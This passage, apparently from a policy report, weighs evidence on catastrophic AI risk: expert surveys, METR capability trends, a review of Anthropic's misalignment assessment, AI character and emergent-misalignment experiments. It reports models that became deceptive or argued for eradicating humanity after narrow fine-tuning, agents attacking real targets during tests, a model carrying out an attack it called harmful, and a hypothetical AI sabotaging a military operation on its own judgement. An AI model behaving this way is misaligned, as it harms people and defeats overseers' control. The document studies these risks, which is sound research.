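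These attacks already do real damage, but they are mixed evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The centre found that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and it said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. If so, f depends largely on the defenders, and an organisation that updates its software can keep it low. But many hospitals and water companies don't follow good practice, and on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*). A thousand break-ins at ordinary firms would do a lot of damage without bringing a collapsed power grid any closer, but break-ins at grid operators might bring it closer.

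In a mature industry, safety analysts can estimate the rate of disasters from the rate of near misses, because they have seen enough of both to know the ratio. For AI, the ratio is unknown and the data on near misses are poor. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts from industry and universities, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Any increase in reported incidents may therefore be partly due to more reporting.

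### How fast abilities are growing

METR also produces the best-known measure of progress in AI. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

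An increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's figure. Some difference is expected because the tasks changed in between. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the original analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

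At METR's rate of progress, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months, which a government planning for the next several years can accept. The more serious possibility is that METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this.

Forecasters have found it hard to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the prediction already felt much too conservative. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, though METR measured it on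 different tasks.

The sharper dispute is about whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models in METR's tests reach about the same success rate on tasks roughly nine times as long. OpenAI's completion rate had doubled since March, so both sets of data show fast growth, but from different levels.

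One reason for the gap is that a computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored new evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

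How well the trend predicts c depends on the kind of catastrophe. It is probably a fair guide for cyberattacks, because an attacker either gets into a network or doesn't, which makes success easy to check. The institute's tests on simulated networks are consistent with the trend. It is a much worse guide to whether a model could carry out a long plan against human opposition, where the model would have to judge people and situations without a score. Developing a biological weapon lies somewhere between the two, because it involves physical work that no computer can check in seconds.

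AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence that METR found most informative, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

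Mowshowitz adds that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, may be less than a year away, and that it would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly. The assessment supports the concern about speed. The prediction of extinction also depends on assumptions about what such systems would do and whether anyone could stop them, which measurements of research output do not establish.

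### A reassurance with a short life

Anthropic has published an estimate of part of the risk. It concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers or users intend. METR examined that conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

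METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

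In terms of the formula, METR thinks P was low because c was low, and it does not vouch for a or f. Such an assessment goes out of date quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they have already more than doubled since July. The review is fair evidence that no catastrophe from misalignment was imminent in the summer of 2026, but it gives no reason to expect the same in the summer of 2027 unless safeguards improve in the meantime. It also leaves out deliberate misuse of a model, which could cause a catastrophe too.

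### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Estimating the risk also requires judgement, because incidents and measurements leave gaps. The most systematic recent attempt to fill them is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 people who work on AI risk in 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Of the 272, 214 completed every round.

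The experts considered 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to weapons. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

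MIT FutureTech, the research group that conducted the study, has published the full scale, which describes each level for ten kinds of harm. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. California's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, could fall at the middle level of this scale.

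A risk's severity score is the average severity level, weighted by the probability an expert gives each level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of an expert who puts 20% on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5. The levels contribute 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25 points, for a score of 2.55.

| Risk | Severity score, business as usual | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
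|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers models that can deceive, design weapons, attack computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI for either purpose, so the two categories overlap. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, so they would be narrow if everyone on the panel were wrong in the same way.

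The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding these chances up, because catastrophes are probably correlated and many of the risks could lead to the same one. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but no more than 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk, if they overlapped completely.

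Mitigation lowered the scores of all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe fell most for some of the most dangerous risks. It fell by ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment, which ended at 9%. The five risks that stayed above 10% were the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

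These falls are a poor estimate of what policy can achieve. The researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, and different experts may have imagined quite different policies. A risk that starts at 21.5% can also fall further than one that starts at 8%. The experts did not rate any particular measure, so the study does not show whether a million pounds would do more against cyberattacks than against biased hiring.

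### How the panel rated today's harms

Unfair discrimination is not among the five highest-scoring risks, so its score was no higher than the 3.44 for false information. It is also not among the five risks that stayed above 10% after mitigation. Since no risk fell below 5%, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe from discrimination is between 5% and 10% in that scenario, compared with 12% for dangerous capabilities.

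In the supplement's written comments, one expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe under business as usual. That answer has a severity score of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, only 0.19 below the panel's score for dangerous capabilities. A risk can therefore score almost as high as the worst on the list, even if catastrophe is ruled out, when at least substantial harm is certain. With mitigation, the same expert still gave a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of severe harm, because they expected systems to go on encoding historical biases and enforcement to be patchy.

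Another expert described two very different kinds of "unfair discrimination". One was governments' deliberate use of AI against minorities such as the Uyghurs, which has already killed people. The other was unintentional bias in recruitment, insurance and lending. This expert thought such bias was sure to cost more than $2 billion a year and that it would be hard to keep the cost under $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, it would reach the study's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe in five years, without any deaths. The rating for "unfair discrimination" therefore combines state persecution with bias in software like the audited hiring tools described in the last section.

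An expert commenting on the neighbouring risk of unequal performance asked whether the study was measuring absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI. This ambiguity is a more basic problem, because the experts may have answered different questions. The two quantities, r and r − r′ in the earlier formula, can differ widely when human recruiters are biased too.

False information ranks highest among the current harms. Its score nearly equals that of dangerous capabilities, although its probability of catastrophe is much lower, at 12.8% compared with 21.5%. The definition covers false statements that AI systems produce inadvertently, such as the wrong voting deadlines that chatbots gave in 2026. Deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.

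Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but 8th when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts which three risks concerned them most, the largest known gap between the two rankings. This category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, misplaced trust in them and the weakening of social ties, so it covers most of what researchers have found about sycophancy. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside the field, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not capture.

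The scale supports the second explanation. Its ten kinds of harm include damage to property, privacy and democratic norms, but not to friendship, learning or mental health. A chatbot that leaves millions of people slightly lonelier and less able to work alone does not clearly fit any of them. An expert could therefore rate it low on the scale and still list it as a top concern without contradiction. A government that used only the severity ranking would almost inevitably miss this harm.

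### Testing the numbers

The study defines "catastrophic" broadly. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest severity level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one of ten columns, and $100 billion in worldwide damage over five years is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after their pilot test because some of the damage already exceeds that amount every year. They acknowledge that the columns may not be equivalent, and that "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

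After mitigation, the panel gave environmental harm the same 12% chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. Few people who worry about engineered pandemics would expect that. The rating makes more sense if the experts who rated environmental harm were thinking about money or ecosystems, while those who rated weapons were thinking about deaths.

Experts scored only risks in the fields they had named as their own, so different people rated the two risks. Environmental harm had 34 raters, weapons and cyberattacks 84, unfair discrimination 100 and dangerous capabilities 120. People tend to enter a field because they think its problem is serious, so this design probably raises most of the ratings. It also weakens comparisons between risks, since a difference may come from the raters. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks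 came first there too, chosen by 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities were in the top five with 21.6%, so their high position doesn't depend only on who rated them.

The five boxes may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, giving catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. The figures are averages of answers that differed widely. An average of about 21.5% could come from a panel that broadly agreed on it, or from one in which a fifth said 80% and everyone else said 7%. Saeri and colleagues report that, in rating severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for unprecedented risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

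Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. In these tournaments, experts and people with a record of accurate prediction forecast the same events and try to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite two tournaments that put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the upper figure and more than 2,000 times the lower one.

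Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a disaster. One of the tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, while the Delphi study set the threshold at one million. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a disaster falls with the square root of its size. A disaster 800 times as large would then be about 28 times less likely, which alone would close most of the gap with the upper figure but leave a large gap with the lower one. The Delphi study also counts financial losses and intangible harms, which would narrow both gaps further by an unknown amount.

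The rest is probably a real disagreement between experts and general forecasters. Research on long-range forecasting has found that experts in a field often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. The forecasters' record is a reason to lean towards them, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years and mostly concerned ordinary events, and no one has a record of predicting unprecedented disasters. Also, the older of the two tournaments published its results in 2023, long before any model could take over a simulated network by itself.

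Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. But the platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is yet another definition. An order of magnitude is also a wide margin, since 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

On this evidence, the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people by 2030 is probably well below 20%, because much of the Delphi figure may reflect financial and intangible harm. It is probably above the tournaments' 0.01%, because that figure concerns a far larger event and predates most of the relevant evidence. Any more precise estimate would rest mainly on personal judgement.

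### Are such estimates too speculative for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are opinions expressed as numbers, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory to base them on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a house fire from many similar fires, and engineers can work out the chance that a known machine fails from the behaviour of its parts. Some of the Delphi experts had a related worry about which risks get attention. One chose biased decisions, scams and misinformation as top concerns because "these risks don't depend on speculative breakthroughs".

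The objection is valid as it applies to the numbers. Estimates that differ by a factor of 60 or 2,000 cannot justify ranking a 12% risk above an 11% one, and they are a poor basis for any rule that needs a precise input. Saeri and colleagues correctly point out that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, but this does not answer someone who doubts the 10% estimate.

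Governments still have reason to account for the risk. Budgeting nothing for an uncertain danger amounts to estimating its probability as zero, which is harder to defend than most estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to act under uncertainty, and they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Better security for hospital networks would qualify, because the attacks of autumn 2026 are reason enough for it. The value of a long ban on training larger models depends almost entirely on how high the risk is, so such a ban would not qualify.

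The objection has also weakened somewhat since 2024, at least for cyberattacks, because much of the chain of events can now be observed. The AI Security Institute can measure whether a model breaks into a hardened network, METR can track how quickly such abilities grow, and two incidents have shown that agents sometimes attack real targets during tests. Most of the remaining speculation is about the later steps, particularly how far the damage would spread. The objection is much stronger for extinction through loss of control, where the case still rests mostly on argument rather than observation.

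A standard that rules out guesses would, if applied evenly, also exclude some of the case for acting on current design. No one has measured the lasting harm from sycophancy or from quick answers, and the expert who doubted that biased software could cost less than $20 billion a year was also guessing. However, researchers can reduce these uncertainties by following users for longer, whereas they can't run a trial of a catastrophe.

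Governments can instead base their response on what they can observe. The World Internet Conference report acknowledges that the conditions that would trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the means to roll a system back or shut it down. One threshold could be a model's success rate in attacking a hardened network, which an official can check.

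Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to check than forecasts of the disaster. Cotra predicted a time horizon in January, thought by March that the prediction was too low, and could compare it with a new measurement in November. If forecasters made similar predictions about the next break-in by an AI agent, or the first AI-assisted attack to shut down a hospital for a week, governments would learn within a year or two whose estimates of the larger risk deserve more weight.

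## Judging whether an early design choice will last

The figures in the last two sections cover harm within a few years at most. A design choice could matter for much longer if companies, lawmakers and users build around it. The harm that researchers can measure today would then be only part of the total, and a government would have reason to act early even on a problem that still looks small. If the choice is easy to undo, the government can wait.

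### The case for AI character

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that working out what character AI systems should have, and getting companies to build it, is among the most valuable things people can do now. They define character as the stable dispositions that shape how a system acts in ethically significant situations, so even a system that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character. The definition also covers the standing instructions and filters around a model, so a company can change a system's character without retraining the model.

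They expect AI systems to advise presidents, draft laws and run whole organisations, which would make AI companies something like hiring managers for much of the world's future workforce. Their historical examples show how much individuals' dispositions can matter. In 1991, Soviet coup leaders ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed. If AI systems held such posts, the outcome could depend on a disposition a company had chosen years earlier.

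Systems that refuse to help with coups or rigged elections would make it harder for a small group to concentrate power. Leaders might make better decisions if their AI advisers looked for solutions that suit both sides and objected to reckless plans. Public reasoning could improve if chatbots were honest about unwelcome ideas and kept out of party politics. An AI's character could also affect the risk of war, since a government may see a rival's AI as a threat when the AI appears to reflect the values of one country or company.

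The last effect is on the chance that AI systems take control from people. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that an aversion to holding power might be easier to train than a precise goal. Several separate safety traits, such as honesty and deference to humans, would leave some protection if one failed. A system with the wrong goals might still cooperate if it strongly disliked taking risks. These are hypotheses, and MacAskill and Davidson's only evidence is that alignment researchers have told them that good character training helped models behave better in new situations.

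Forethought's *AI for decision advice* informally compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in several high-stakes scenarios with what its author thinks an AI system should ideally say. The chatbots often went straight into a detailed analysis when they lacked the context to give a useful one, and they raised ethical considerations less often than the author wanted. One person's scenarios and preferences are weak evidence, but they suggest that developers have given little attention to this part of their systems' character.

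### The general and the regiment

In one of MacAskill and Davidson's paired scenarios, a general planning a coup orders the AI system that manages the creation of a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. In the first version, the system obeys the law itself, but its developer never prohibited it from creating other systems that don't, so it complies. In the second version, it recognises the plan, refuses the order and reports him.

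A developer could close that gap today by adding one sentence to the rules. Making the rule work would be harder, because the system would have to recognise a coup from instructions that may look like ordinary staff work.

The general could also get around a refusal by splitting the job into innocent-looking parts, switching to another company's model or having engineers retrain this one. Each takes time and involves more people who might talk, so a refusal could help without making the coup impossible. But a system that reports its commanders will sometimes be mistaken, and a false report of a coup could start a crisis. In another scenario, a model with admirable values sabotages a military operation that it considers unjust, and the military switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

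MacAskill and Davidson claim that the choice between the ethical system and the obedient one matters a great deal, but not that the ethical system is better. This weakens the practical case for acting early, because a government that doesn't know which disposition is better could do as much harm as good by making one permanent. If early choices tend to last, that is a reason to make them carefully and to keep them open for as long as possible.

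### Will competition wash the choice out?

The main objection that MacAskill and Davidson consider is that developers have much less freedom than this suggests. Companies have to please customers, the public and sometimes armed forces. These pressures might push all of them towards the same extremely helpful and perhaps flattering system. Alternatively, companies might let users customise a system's character, which would make the developer's own choice matter less.

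Users' instructions also limit how much a system's character matters. A system can express little of its character in a task with one correct answer, and a determined user can ignore its objections, trick it or retrain it. Suppose an AI company is deciding how to divide its computing power between making models safer and making them more capable. Its AI adviser might influence the decision slightly, but the leadership's priorities and the market would matter far more.

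MacAskill and Davidson reply that these constraints are loose. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already differ in meaningful ways, and users often have no fixed idea of what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot how to choose a candidate would probably accept many kinds of answer. There is reasonable evidence for this reply, at least for now. In the October election tests, error rates on voting questions ranged from about a tenth to a third among products on sale at the same time. The tests measured accuracy rather than character, but the market had not forced the companies to a common standard even on something that is easy to check. MacAskill and Davidson also expect competition to constrain developers less if progress becomes very fast and only one or a few companies lead, though nobody can test that forecast yet.

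They also think that some changes would do a lot of good at almost no cost. For example, constitutional crises are so rare that the market puts no direct pressure on how a system behaves in one. The reasoning is sound, but that rarity also gives a developer few chances to find out whether a change has worked. The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed that a model can call an attack harmful and still carry it out. Establishing that a model will follow a rule about coups may take a great deal of work, even though the rule is easy to write. Other beneficial changes, such as making a chatbot less flattering, may lose a company users from the start.

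A further reply is that early work could ease a transition that will happen anyway. The US government will not accept a system that might try to overthrow it, and China's leaders will not want foreign armies to use systems that would help to overthrow the Communist Party. MacAskill and Davidson propose that developers work out acceptable terms with such powerful groups in advance, which they call "compromise alignment", because governments might otherwise seize companies or threaten war. They cite no case in which this has worked. Part of the objection also still stands, because if governments are going to dictate these parts of a system's character, the developer's early choice about them will not last. The benefit would be reaching the same result with less conflict.

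Technical limits may also keep an early choice from lasting. The methods that shape a chatbot's character today may not work on a system far more capable than any human. MacAskill and Davidson expect most of the benefit to come before such a system exists, so their argument could hold even if the methods later stop working. It would be much less persuasive to someone who cares only about what happens afterwards.

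Their remaining reply is path dependence. They think AI could settle into any of several stable patterns, and that early events may decide which. If so, competition would preserve an early choice instead of removing it. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that a choice becomes very hard to reverse.

### Network protocols, cigarettes and railway gauges

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of path dependence in the history of the internet. The US Department of Defense designed the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another. Specialists noticed security problems early. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems safer.

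In 1988, the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program that he intended only to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained. By 2002, so many companies, governments and users had a stake in the network that its flaws had become locked in, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

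The case is better evidence that the flaws lasted than of how much they cost. The California report puts the damage at "millions of dollars annually" and, in the next sentence, puts consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP. Even 0.9% of US GDP is more than $200 billion, far more than the first figure suggests. The report also acknowledges that the early design made the enormous benefits of a global network possible, so a more secure design might have had drawbacks too.

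The report's other two long case studies describe industries that kept what they knew from the public. In 1966, US regulators required cigarette packs to carry only one line, saying smoking "may be hazardous", after companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the danger, but the litigation that revealed this was not settled until 1998. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain.

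Companies that profited from the existing arrangement, and knew more about it than regulators did, delayed stronger warnings on cigarettes. No technical standard stopped a government from requiring one in 1967. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Even so, tobacco may be a closer parallel than the internet for a flattering chatbot, because flattery also brings customers back. Bommasani and colleagues also give shorter examples, including seat belts and building codes, which show that governments can change an established product.

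*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) adds the example of railways. Britain settled its "gauge war" over track width with an Act of Parliament in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Such lock-in often depends less on technical merit than on sunk costs, routine and the need for many parties to coordinate.

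Changing a chatbot mostly doesn't require that kind of coordination. An AI company can rewrite its chatbot's standing instructions without asking anyone, whereas a railway company that changed its gauge alone would cut itself off from its neighbours. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers have more control over AI than the internet's designers had over their network, and that developers can test models in isolation. The historical cases therefore best support worrying about choices that many parties would have to reverse together. The rules for how different companies' AI agents interact could become such a choice.

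### How a choice could reach the next generation of models

MacAskill and Davidson describe several ways a choice could persist even if its developer remained free to change it, including through public expectations. People who grow used to assistants with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people who grow used to pure tools might resent an assistant that objects. Companies would then build what their customers expected. MacAskill and Davidson cite large changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition as evidence that opinion is still malleable. But these examples also count against persistence, since they show the public changing its mind about technologies that were already in use.

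Regulation is a better-documented way for an early choice to last. The weak cigarette warning of 1966 and the Gauge Act both fixed a choice in law, and a law stays in force until someone gathers the votes to change it. Companies also adapt to a law, so they then have something to lose if it is repealed. However, a legislature can reverse a default across a whole industry at once, which no single company can do.

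Company habits could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because employees may resist changing what they have always done. This is plausible, since it happens in other organisations, but MacAskill and Davidson give no evidence from AI companies. OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering update, which suggests that habits are weak when a mistake is recent and embarrassing. They may be stronger for a default that nobody notices, such as answering every question immediately and in full.

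An early design choice can also last through training data. A model learns from what people write, its answers influence what they write next, and later models learn from that. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically, with one AI system and N − 1 users all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes observations and also consults the AI system, which combines all the users' beliefs. The system gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the system's. A weight of 1 means that the other's belief counts as much as one's own.

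The trouble is that users treat the system as an independent source. Part of what it tells them is their own earlier opinion, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The system then learns from their excessive confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will almost surely never settle on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and will almost surely reach it otherwise. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in.

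If λ₁ stays the same as the group grows, the condition is almost impossible to avoid with hundreds of millions of users. If the system instead divides a total weight of 1 among its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the left-hand side becomes λ₂. The group then reaches the truth as long as users trust the system no more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink in larger groups.

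The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was the agents' own opinions. On all four controversial topics tested, the agents converged on a view near one extreme. All the agents were copies of one small model, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority, so the simulation is weak evidence of how people would behave.

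To study people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT models through another website. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in diversity turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. But over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, after controlling for user identity, all six estimated effects of the updates were losses of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. Other changes around the same dates could also have affected the trend. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it is too mixed to show that any belief has become locked in.

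Early design choices can also last because AI systems help to build their successors, and this matters more as they do more of the research. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early choices that leave lasting traces in later models, such as the selection of training text or the instructions that encode a company's or a government's policy. A trait might also pass from one model to the next without anyone choosing it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that language models can transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. But developers can choose again with each new model. No one has yet tracked a trait through several generations of commercial models, which would show how often they do.

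### Narrow training with broad effects

A small design choice can also create a large risk within a single model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, giving the finished model further training on that one task. As Domingues and colleagues recount, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

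*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes control experiments in which models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the researchers presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the intention the examples implied seems to have mattered.

One explanation is that a model already contains something like a harmful persona before the fine-tuning, and that the narrow examples strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Domingues and colleagues still regard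 the cause as an open question, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on 13 sets of examples. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. If r₀ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate afterwards, the shift is

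Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model misbehaves every time. The table gives average results for five of the models.

| Model | Overall shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
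| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Gemma-4-31B became considerably more deceptive, although it looks almost unaffected overall. If a model deceived in half of the test cases before fine-tuning, a shift of 0.425 would raise that to about 71%. The usual test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight general questions from Betley's team, can miss such changes. Across the eight models, training on insecure code increased discrimination but produced a score of 0.00 on those questions.

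The two newest models had the smallest overall shifts, which is encouraging. But the near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be an artefact, because the fine-tuning method altered only part of that model's unusual architecture. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability. Each combination of model and data also had only one run.

Fixing a misaligned model seems to be harder than preventing the problem. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, which brought the rate down only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Some other fixes only hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. Noticing the change is the difficult step, because a developer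 that notices it can go back to an earlier copy of the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions will produce misaligned answers afterwards. This might help developers decide what to test.

These experiments show that an apparently commercial decision, such as training a chatbot to give bolder financial tips, can make a model less safe in unrelated ways. Whether such changes could lead to catastrophe remains untested. Of the eight behaviours, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons increased least, with an average shift of no more than 0.176 in any model. The tests measured only what models wrote, and a model that writes hostile answers may be unable to act on them.

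### Smaller harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) links current design to catastrophe without assuming that a superintelligent system takes over. Most writing about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, imagines a "decisive" event such as this. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

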